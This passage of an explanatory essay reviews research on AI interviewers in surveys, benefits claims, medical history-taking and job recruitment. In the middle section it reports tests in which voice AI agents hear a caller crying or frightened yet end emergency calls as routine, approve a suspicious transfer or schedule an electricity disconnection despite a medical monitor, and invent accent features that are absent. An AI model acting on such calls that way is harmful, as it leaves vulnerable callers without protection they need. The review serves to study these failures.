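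An AI could help by finding the two passages, linking each to its place in the recording and drafting a neutral question. It could also do harm by listing every discrepancy between two long interviews, whereas a tired official might notice three. At the average rate Herlihy and colleagues found, an honest refugee who gave 200 details would have about 64 changes or additions on the list. The official would need to ask about the few that could change the decision and disregard the rest, and the software should not turn the total into a credibility score.

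## Chatbots and voice agents as survey interviewers

The Home Office doesn't show asylum applicants its AI summaries, so they can't point out mistakes. A chatbot that conducts the interview can tell people how it understood an answer and ask whether that is right. Survey researchers have tried this and other kinds of follow-up question with chatbots and voice agents. The people in these studies had no benefit or visa at stake, so the results show how AI interviewers perform when people have little reason to hide anything.

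### Three kinds of follow-up question

In July 2024, researchers at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the experiment described in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. In a chat window, about 1,800 US adults from an online panel answered survey questions about the most important problem facing the country, the state of the economy, their main source of news and their job. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already old at the time.

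The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group got no follow-up questions. In another, the chatbot could ask for more detail (an elaboration probe) or respond to an answer that didn't seem to fit the question (a relevance probe). For example, when someone gave their job as "Contractor", the chatbot asked what type of contracting work they did. When someone described their job as "per week 35 hours", it explained that it had asked about the type of work.

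The last group got confirmation probes. The chatbot assigned each answer to a category, such as "cost of living", named the category and asked, "Is that correct?" If the person said no, or if the chatbot hadn't found a category, it showed them a list to choose from.

### More detail, at a price

Human coders judged the quality of each answer without knowing which group it came from. Elaboration and relevance probes made answers to the opinion questions considerably more specific and better explained. In one illustration, a person answers "inflation", the chatbot asks which aspect matters most, and the person adds "high prices of groceries". The probes didn't make answers more relevant or complete, but nearly all the answers were relevant to begin with. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison for news and jobs, because the group without follow-ups chose those answers from a list.

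The extra words seem to have added few new concepts. After a follow-up, people's vocabulary was no more varied, and no more distinct from other people's. But word statistics are a crude guide to whether a follow-up helped. In the housing claim, "He leaves next month" could change the decision even though its words are all common. A long account of how the brother lost his flat would count as a better explanation but wouldn't affect the decision.

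Chats with elaboration or relevance probes lasted 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 4.1 minutes with confirmation probes and 3.1 without follow-ups. The table of completions in the *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* preprint shows that 88 people (13%) dropped out of the elaboration or relevance group, compared with 64 (10%) of the confirmation group and 43 (7%) of the group without follow-ups. The preprint's text links the 88 dropouts to confirmation probes, but its other results fit the table. Most of the extra dropouts left at the first question. Those who stayed found the survey only slightly harder and more frustrating, but the people who disliked it most had probably left before they could be asked about it.

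Some of this burden was avoidable, because the chatbot followed up on at least 96% of the answers to each question. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a more selective system, in which a language model assigns job titles to official categories during the interview and asks about tasks, industry or qualifications only if the title is too vague. It coded jobs about as reliably as trained human coders. The UK Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* also uses a language model to ask about jobs and industries. The answer "chef" doesn't identify the industry, and a chef in the armed forces needs one code for being a chef and another for working in defence.

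A benefits agency could likewise have its AI ask only for facts that might change the decision. But it couldn't rely on vague answers to identify missing facts, since a clear answer can also leave them out, as the "2" on the housing form did.

### "Is that correct?"

The confirmation probes took less time, but the answers to them were hard to trust. People accepted 92% to 96% of the chatbot's categories. When human coders classified a sample of the same kind of answers, they agreed with only 61% to 91% of the chatbot's categories.

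| Subject | Categories people accepted | Categories coders agreed with | Estimated minimum share of disputed categories that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% | 80% |
| Economy: good or bad | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Economy: reasons | 96% | 67% | 90% |
| News source | 93% | 61% | 80% |
| Job | 92% | 78% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, out of 100 categories that the chatbot assigned to people's reasons for their view of the economy, the coders would agree with 67 and dispute 33, while the people themselves would accept 96. At most 67 of those 96 are categories the coders agreed with, so people would accept at least 29 of the 33 disputed ones. These are rough estimates because the coders checked only 100 answers per question.

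The coders may also have been wrong, since a coder who reads only "contractor" has to guess at work the contractor knows firsthand. The two sets of figures differ by an average of about 19 percentage points, while *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for acquiescence in human surveys. The 19 points and the 10% aren't strictly comparable, but acquiescence may well explain only part of the difference.

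Fewer than 5% of people chose "none of the above", although coders put 10% to 40% of answers there, depending on the question. The researchers treat this as further evidence of acquiescence, but choosing a category that is close enough looks more like satisficing, because it spares people from explaining what was wrong with the others. The published questionnaire also seems to list "none of the above" only for the news question, so some people may not have had the option.

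When people rejected the chatbot's category, they often picked a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot seldom badly misrepresented anyone. That is reassuring for a survey, but in a decision about a housing allowance, similar categories such as "guest" and "member of the household" can lead to opposite outcomes.

An AI that ends an interview with "Have I understood you correctly?" should therefore expect many people to approve a summary even when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 summaries right, and people accept 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The 80% is in line with the table, and the other numbers are invented. Then 962 people say yes, and 80 of them have approved a wrong summary. The error rate is about 8% among accepted summaries, compared with 10% among all summaries. A no is much more informative,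 because 20 of the 38 rejected summaries are wrong, so the AI should stop and find out why the person objected.

Confirmation is even less useful when the person has misunderstood the original question. If the AI tells the housing applicant that it has recorded two people in her household, she will agree, because that is what she meant to say. A clerk may later treat the yes in her file as proof that she checked the facts.

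A summary can also be incomplete even when the respondent confirms it. When the NORC chatbot found several categories in one answer, which was uncommon, it asked about only one of them. The respondent could truthfully confirm that category without learning that the chatbot had found others or missed one.

The researchers suggest replacing the yes/no question with a list in which the chatbot's category is already selected. They didn't test this, and people may accept a preselected answer just as readily. For a decision, it would be better to ask about the fact that matters, for instance "When did your brother arrive, and how long is he staying?", because the applicant then has no summary to agree with. Before launch, an agency could also show volunteers summaries with planted mistakes and count how many object. If most don't, the agency would know not to treat a real applicant's yes as confirmation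 that a summary is correct.

### Longer interviews

Newer AI interviewers can ask several follow-up questions in a row, and people usually tell them more than they would write or say in answer to a fixed question. Most studies don't check whether the additional information is correct.

For *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues questioned 317 homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewed 139 of them, professional interviewers spoke to 24, and the other 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions. People said an average of 952 words to the AI, 1,404 to the professionals and 609 in answer to the fixed questions.

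The AI interviews covered more topics than the fixed questions, and not only because they were longer. In a comparison based on 24 interviews of each type, the AI interviews revealed about 112 different customer needs, compared with 109 for the professionals and 76 for the fixed questions. This broader coverage could help an agency learn which unusual households its form has overlooked.

The researchers then tested whether the longer interviews improved predictions of people's answers. They gave a language model each participant's interview and had it predict how that person would rate advertisements they hadn't discussed. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, predictions scored 0.74 with either the AI interviews or the fixed questions, and 0.73 with demographic facts alone. The extra 343 words per person therefore brought no measurable improvement, though the prediction method may have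 been at fault, since the model's reasoning often differed from that of the person it was imitating. The researchers measured length, richness and prediction, but did not check whether people's accounts of their purchases were true. Deng and colleagues note that, outside recruitment, earlier studies had mainly measured things like topic coverage and participants' ratings.

Some people don't finish longer interviews. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI interviewed people in Germany about migration, by voice or text chat. The researchers assigned 1,039 people but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter because people had to type in an identification number and the records then failed to match. Many others didn't finish, especially those who had to use voice. Of the voice users, 56% had no trouble giving answers, compared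 with 79% of those who typed. Most people who could choose picked text chat.

Voice users who finished said about 609 words on average, twice as many as people who typed. People in the chat gave shorter and shorter answers after about the tenth exchange, which suggests they were getting tired. Participants felt the AI interview captured their views much better than a standard survey, yet many, especially those who had typed, would rather do the standard survey next time. Wuttke and colleagues measured what people talked about and how they rated the experience, but didn't measure whether their answers were accurate. In a benefits system, people who can't get the microphone to work or who mistype their number could lose their claim, so they would need another way to apply.

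The same team found that a newer model can make an interviewer worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study, and the team tried it with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o. GPT-5 strayed from the subject and asked too many follow-up questions, so the team went back to GPT-4o.

Many people hang up on AI telephone interviewers before the questions begin. In the second of two pilots described in *AI Telephone Surveying*, an AI called 104 members of a US survey panel in April 2025. Seventy picked up. The introduction told them they were speaking to an AI, and 29 hung up during it. Thirty finished the survey, which had one version with 123 questions and another with 46. The researchers, some of whom built the system, measured completion and satisfaction but not accuracy.

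However, the first pilot showed one way that an AI can introduce errors. If someone answered "liberal" when the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the AI sometimes recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking. The developers changed the AI to ask which one the person meant. If they had not reviewed the calls, the error would have looked like an ordinary answer in the data. An agency should therefore keep people's own words next to the category the AI assigns, and a recording if the interview is spoken.

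Speech recognition adds errors. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* reports an average word error rate of about 10.9% for live transcription in research from 2024, or around 65 errors in a 600-word answer. The rate for the best systems overall was about 5%, and newer systems are probably better. Errors matter more in open answers because the AI has no list of valid answers to compare the transcript with. A system that mishears "he isn't staying" as "he is staying" may then base its next question on that error.

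### Hearing distress without acting on it

A transcript also leaves out how someone sounds. Deng and colleagues' interviewer converted speech to text and based its next question on the text alone. Newer real-time voice systems process the sound itself, so they could in principle detect that a person is crying or frightened.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested whether voice AI systems act on how a caller sounds. They used four commercial systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Alibaba. Each system played the official or agent in three kinds of telephone call, with a synthetic voice as the caller. The caller's words always suggested that everything was in order, but the voice suggested otherwise. Each system handled each kind of call five times, for a total of 20 calls of each kind.

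| Situation | What the caller says | How the caller sounds | What the systems did | Acted on the voice after a stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency dispatcher calls back after a dropped call | It was an accident and everything is fine | Crying | Ended all 20 calls as routine | 1 of 20 |
| A bank checks a transfer of $8,400 | The transfer is authorised | Frightened | Approved 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
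| A community centre recruits volunteers | Sign me up | Sarcastic | Enrolled the caller in all 20 | 1 of 20 |

Three of the four systems could recognise these cues. When the researchers played a clip and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these three answered yes far more often for the emotional version than for the neutral one. The fourth, Alibaba's smaller model, couldn't reliably tell the two versions apart. Five human listeners recognised the emotion in every emotional clip.

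The researchers then told the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded, which made little difference in most cases. OpenAI's system escalated three of the five frightened transfers, but also three of the five calm ones. The stronger instruction in the table, not to rely on the words alone if the voice suggested a problem, worked fairly well for the bank. In the emergency calls, the systems more often mentioned the caller's distress and then hung up anyway.

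The test used three situations, five calls each and synthetic voices, so it can't show how often this happens to real callers. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports a larger test, run in September, with 28 voice systems and 183 scenarios. Each scenario kept the words the same and changed the sound in a way that should change the response. For example, a debtor offers to pay $40 and says it is all they have until Friday. The agent should take the payment if the debtor sounds calm, but switch to a hardship review if they are sobbing.

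When the sound showed that the caller needed protection, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They overreacted to 12% of ordinary calls. A system that read only a transcript did worse, at 58% and 15%, so many of the voice systems benefited somewhat from the sound. But in one call, a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection and none put it on hold, which the rules required.

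Those four systems responded much better to alarm than to quieter signs of trouble. When they recognised panic, gasping or grief, they responded only to the words in 6% of cases, compared with 52% for states such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. A confused tone may be the only outward sign that a benefits applicant has misunderstood a question. However, Mangla chose these comparisons after seeing the data, and most of the voices were synthetic. An automated judge also approved most of the clips, but it agreed with human listeners on only a third of those they both checked.

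On emotional calls, the leading systems did better than a transcript-only system when the scenario included an explicit rule for what to do, but showed no clear advantage when they had to work that out themselves. A Google model acted correctly on 40% of the emotional calls that came without a rule. That rose to 83% when the prompt included both the rule and a description of the caller's voice. The description came from the test's own specification, so a system that had to describe the voice itself would probably do worse.

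This may also explain part of the difference between the two tests, since Bartelds and colleagues' basic instructions for the emergency and bank calls didn't mention the caller's voice. An agency should write down what its voice agent must do when someone cries or sounds confused, and test the agent with calls that use the same words in different voices. As Bartelds and colleagues point out, checking transcripts won't reveal the problem, because a transcript that ends with "everything's fine" looks normal.

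The rules should let an agent's reading of an applicant's emotions affect only how the interview continues. The agent could pause, ask a simpler question, offer to call back or transfer the applicant to a human. If it has misjudged the voice, the applicant loses a few minutes. Letting the reading count for or against a claim would be much riskier, because an applicant may sound frightened for reasons unrelated to whether their answers are true. Voice systems can also report sounds that aren't there. Bartelds and colleagues tested four systems on synthetic voices with various accents reading passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. When asked about the accent, three of the systems mostly named the country in the passage and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording.

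## Describing symptoms to a medical AI

Someone who asks a chatbot about a worrying symptom usually has less reason to hide things than a benefits claimant, but still has to work out which facts matter. A student with a terrible headache may describe the pain but not mention that it came on suddenly at the cinema, because he doesn't know that a sudden start can mean bleeding around the brain. The woman with her brother on the sofa left out his moving date for much the same reason.

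Doctors make up for this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis. With general-purpose chatbots, the patient usually asks the questions, and the chatbot answers from whatever the patient happened to mention. Some newer medical systems take a history, meaning they question the patient before suggesting anything.

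### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people handle medical scenarios with general-purpose chatbots. They had 1,298 UK adults each read one or two of ten scenarios and respond as if they were the patient at home, in a study at the University of Oxford. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

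The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, to see how well they did without a person in between.

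The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| Model | When the model read the full scenario | When the model talked to a participant | In the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the figure fell by about 26 percentage points when the facts came from a participant instead of the written scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. So some information was lost when participants told the model the facts, and even more was lost when they used its replies to answer.

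Some of the drop may come from list length, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants listed 1.33. But participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random.

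The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models were also weaker at recommending a course of action than at naming conditions, and chose the right one only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario.

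### What the transcripts revealed

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but in the other nine they never did. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

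These participants had a written description of their symptoms. Real patients have to notice their symptoms first, and may be frightened or in pain, so they could leave out more. But they also have more reason to make an effort than someone who is paid £2.25 and isn't ill, and some participants may have done just enough to get by. We therefore can't easily tell whether real patients would leave out more or less.

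Several participants also narrowed what the chatbot could say by relying mainly on closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Officials and interviewers can use such questions to lead the people affected by a decision, but here those people were leading the AI. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, the chatbot focused too much on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

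Which of the two losses matters more depends on who makes the decision. When an AI assesses a housing claim, the applicant doesn't have to choose between its suggestions, so the main danger is that a decisive fact never reaches the AI. Information can still get lost when the agency tells the applicant which documents to send or how to appeal.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are far behind current ones. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much. A newer model would have to improve on these results mainly by asking better questions and explaining its answers more clearly.

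### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that each model's score was largely unrelated to how well its users did. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, well above the usual pass mark of about 60%, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

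Whoever writes an exam question has already selected the facts needed to answer it, so a model could pass every exam without having to notice that a fact was missing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls these questions preformulated cases, and argues that a good score on them is no evidence of how a model handles the earlier stage, when a patient has said only a little.

Simulated patients performed differently from real people, even though they seem like a better test because they have a conversation. Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios to other language models, told them to play the patient, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for real people. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right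 course of action or none did.

The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another at choosing what to do, real people did only about two to three points better. Simulated patients' success at naming relevant conditions had no relationship to real people's.

The likely reason is that a simulated patient has access to the whole scenario, describes it in clear sentences and understands the reply much as the other model meant it. The simulated survey respondents had a similar advantage, since they knew a neighbourhood that most real residents had never heard of. Developers could tell a simulated patient to be vague or forgetful, but it would then leave out only the kinds of details that developers already expected people to leave out.

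### Microsoft's AI and the ideal patient

Microsoft designed MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) to choose what information to gather about a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests it on simulated consultations based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when they ask for it.

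In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates it after each answer, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third opposes expensive tests that would add little information. The panel then agrees on whether to ask more questions, order tests or make a diagnosis.

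Microsoft published new results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical cases from an emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These large differences are good evidence that an AI can identify which facts it is missing and ask for them.

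Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted this approach with exam questions. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But the simulated cases also begin with a summary, though a short one, and the gatekeeper answers questions much more reliably than a real patient would. Patients can forget visits, mix up dates or feel too embarrassed to answer. The gatekeeper also replies in clinical language, so the AI never has to work out what "a funny feeling" means.

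When the case file contains no answer, the gatekeeper invents a finding that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this, because "not available" would have hinted that a question was off track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight as possible problems. But real patients often don't know the answer, and some confidently give a wrong one.

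The benchmark's rules, as Nori and colleagues described them in 2025, also favour questions that suit a file better than a person. The gatekeeper refuses overly vague or broad requests, so it might well reject "Tell me everything that happened", the kind of open prompt that drew the most accurate accounts from children and from adults with intellectual disabilities. The benchmark also charges the same $300 for a visit however many questions the AI asks before it orders a test, whereas a real patient would get tired or leave if asked too many.

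The Oxford results suggest that MAI-DxO will do worse with real patients, but they can't show how much worse, because MAI-DxO leads the conversation and the Oxford chatbots mostly didn't. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where physicians will also assess the patients independently.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

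The same medical centre has already tried a history-taking system from Google called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before they saw a doctor. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses it to choose the next question. Before it suggests any diagnoses, it summarises the information it has gathered and prompts the patient to correct any errors. The patient's doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

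The study mainly measured safety and the quality of the conversations. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. The supervising physician stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that the patient's past operation was still to come.

The researchers also followed the records of 98 patients for eight weeks to establish their final diagnoses. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the final diagnosis for 88 patients (90%), and AMIE ranked it first for 55 (56%). This is impressive for a system that couldn't examine anyone or see their medical records. However, the doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, which may have increased the agreement between them. For 52 of the patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis.

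Brodeur and colleagues only partly checked for missing information. Physicians who read the chats judged the patient's past medical history inadequate in two cases, family history in four and medication history in one. Someone reading a chat can notice a question that AMIE didn't ask, but usually can't tell whether the patient left out a symptom. The researchers could have looked for omitted symptoms by checking which important facts came out only at the appointment, but their main results don't include this comparison.

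Omissions may also become harder to correct once a doctor has a good summary. Doctors told the researchers that they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more checking them. That leaves more time for discussion, but a doctor who mainly checks the facts in a summary may be less likely to notice that one is missing.

The chats revealed that two patients wanted to discuss something other than their stated reason for booking an appointment. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. The study excluded both topics, so neither patient could continue. Two cases are weak evidence, but a form that relied on the stated reason would have missed both concerns.

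The study left out many people who might find it hard to describe their symptoms. Participants needed good English, a computer and a single main complaint that wasn't an emergency, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They all knew a physician was watching, so the study can't show whether patients would admit more to AMIE in private or hold back because they distrusted it. Fewer than half of the participants thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

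AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had asked enough. It rose by a similar amount during a conversation whether or not AMIE's final list of possible diagnoses was right. The list improved with further questions in successful conversations, but in unsuccessful ones only AMIE's confidence rose. Brodeur and colleagues compare this to doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early.

### PreA in two Chinese hospitals

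The largest test with real patients was a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA (short for "pre-assessment"). Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran the trial at two hospitals in western China, in a health system where many patients go straight to a specialist without a referral. PreA runs on a small OpenAI model, lets patients speak or type, and simplifies its language for people who read poorly. It asks about the patient's problem over eight to ten exchanges, then writes a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

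The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. One group of patients used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it at all, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from staff made no significant difference, so most participants could evidently manage alone. But the trial accepted only people who could communicate by mobile phone or whose carers could do so for them.

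The specialists took about 15 seconds to read a PreA report, so they still saved roughly a minute per patient. But patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, which brought their total to 6.7 minutes, compared with 4.4 in the group without it. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describes the time saving as partly a transfer of effort from doctors to patients.

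Patients might welcome this if the extra minutes revealed facts that a rushed doctor would have missed. But the trial measured time and satisfaction, and Basu points out that it did not check diagnoses against a reliable standard, count repeat visits or record harm. Participating doctors also saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues. PreA may not be the reason, because the trial did not assign doctors at random, but hospitals could easily use the time it saves to see more patients instead of asking each one more questions.

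The specialists rated the PreA reports 3.69 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, against 1.73 for the other group's reports. This is a weak comparison, because the other group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with their doctor (3.99 against 3.44), but they knew which group they were in.

Tao and colleagues came closest to checking for missing information when they had experts compare PreA's reports with the specialists' notes on 576 patients. The histories largely agreed in 65.8% of cases. Most of the others couldn't be compared because the specialist's notes were blank. The specialists had also read PreA's report before writing their notes, so a symptom that PreA missed could easily be missing from both. Basu wants future trials to count how often a chatbot like this omits an important finding, invents one or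 biases the doctor.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a newer study, has a similar gap. It compared two language-model agents that prepare patients for appointments, one of which is based on Google's Gemini and follows a set sequence of steps. Patients who used this structured agent reported feeling better prepared and more capable of handling the visit, but these ratings don't show whether they had mentioned their most important symptom.

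Researchers could measure omissions by picking some patients at random and having a doctor take a full history without seeing the chatbot's report. They would then count the facts that could change the diagnosis and appear in only one of the two histories. Patients may remember more in the second interview, so researchers should vary which interview comes first. A benefits agency could run the same test with an experienced caseworker.

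### Teaching a model to ask first

Before testing a model on real people, developers can check whether it asks for missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes testing a model's first contact with a patient. It uses models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction on how to handle a new patient. The test checks whether they ask key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plan, allow for uncertainty when judging urgency, and leave notes that a clinician can use.

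An agency could build a simple version of this test from its old cases. It would remove one decisive fact from each, such as the date when the brother moves out, and record whether the AI asks for it, decides anyway or passes the case to a human. The test should also include some complete cases, because otherwise an AI could get a perfect score by asking everyone 40 questions.

A model can also learn bad habits from the interviews in its training data. Before the trial, Tao and colleagues made a second version of PreA by training it further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics, whose average length ranged from about a minute and a half to four minutes. Experts rated the second version's history-taking 3.86 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for the original. The second version skipped questions that medical guidelines recommend, gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and copied the unfriendly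 tone of some of the doctors.

The patients in these conversations were simulated, so the difference might be larger or smaller with real ones. Still, an agency that trains an AI on its caseworkers' past interviews should expect it to learn their shortcuts as well as their skills. If caseworkers rarely asked how long a guest was staying, the AI may rarely ask either.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

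The wording of a question can also determine whether a patient mentions a second problem. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (2007) with 20 family doctors in the United States and 224 patients. Before the visit, patients wrote down what they wanted to discuss. The doctors saw their first few patients as usual. With the rest, once a patient had explained the main reason for coming, half the doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other half replaced "anything" with "something".

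Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of the concerns that would otherwise have gone unaddressed, while asking about "anything else" had no clear effect compared with ordinary visits. Neither question made visits noticeably longer. The usual explanation is that English speakers mostly use "any" in negative sentences and in questions that expect a no, so "anything else" sounds like a polite way to finish.

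Asking about "something else" favors a yes, which raises the risk of acquiescence. But patients who heard it did not bring up more concerns that were missing from their written lists, so it seems to have drawn out real concerns rather than created new ones. It might work less well when reporting an extra problem can increase a payment. An AI interviewer could also copy the researchers by having people list what they want to raise before it asks its own questions, then returning to any items it hasn't covered.

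This kind of question brings out only what people already think is worth mentioning. The student with the headache might mention a rash, but he wouldn't mention that the headache started suddenly, because he wouldn't think of that as a separate problem. The AI would still have to ask how the headache began.

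## Job interviews by AI, and when there is enough evidence to decide

The medical trials could show that an AI saved time or pleased patients, but they could seldom show whether its questions led to better decisions. Recruitment firms can check this more directly, because they can see who takes a job and who stays in it.

### An experiment with 70,000 applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications that the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received between March and June 2025 for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm found 67,056 eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the rest choose between the two.

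The AI and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work, experience and career goals. At the start of each call, the AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own.

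| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants who started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Applicants still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters still in the job after a month | 82% | 82% |

Applicants whom the firm assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The higher offer rate alone would prove little, since recruiters may have been too generous to people they had never spoken to, but the additional hires didn't leave any faster. In both groups, 82% of the people who started were still there a month later (last row, calculated from the two above it). The AI's 17% advantage in retention among all applicants therefore came from more people starting rather than from starters staying longer.

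Part of the explanation may be that the AI rarely cut an interview short. The researchers classified the transcripts and found that human recruiters ended 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did so in 7% of its interviews. Stopping early saves time, but it leaves no chance to correct a misunderstanding if, for example, the applicant misunderstood a question about commuting. The researchers did not test whether recruiters had turned away suitable people by stopping early.

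The AI also reached people sooner, which matters when they are applying to several firms at once. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median wait for first contact was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 with a human. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after one they had held themselves. The whole process was slightly slower with the AI, at 22 days compared with 19.

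In 5% of the AI's transcribed interviews, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in 7% the system had a technical fault. The comparison counted these failures, because it included everyone the firm had assigned to the AI group, and that group still did better. A firm with a steady supply of applicants can manage without the ones it loses this way, but a benefits agency would have to call each of those people back.

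### One guide, different follow-ups

In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the AI's advantage to "adaptive standardization". The AI follows the same guide for every applicant but fits its follow-up questions to the person. For example, it might ask every applicant about work experience, then ask one about a two-year gap and another about leaving three jobs in a year. The recruiter can still compare the two because both have covered the same subject.

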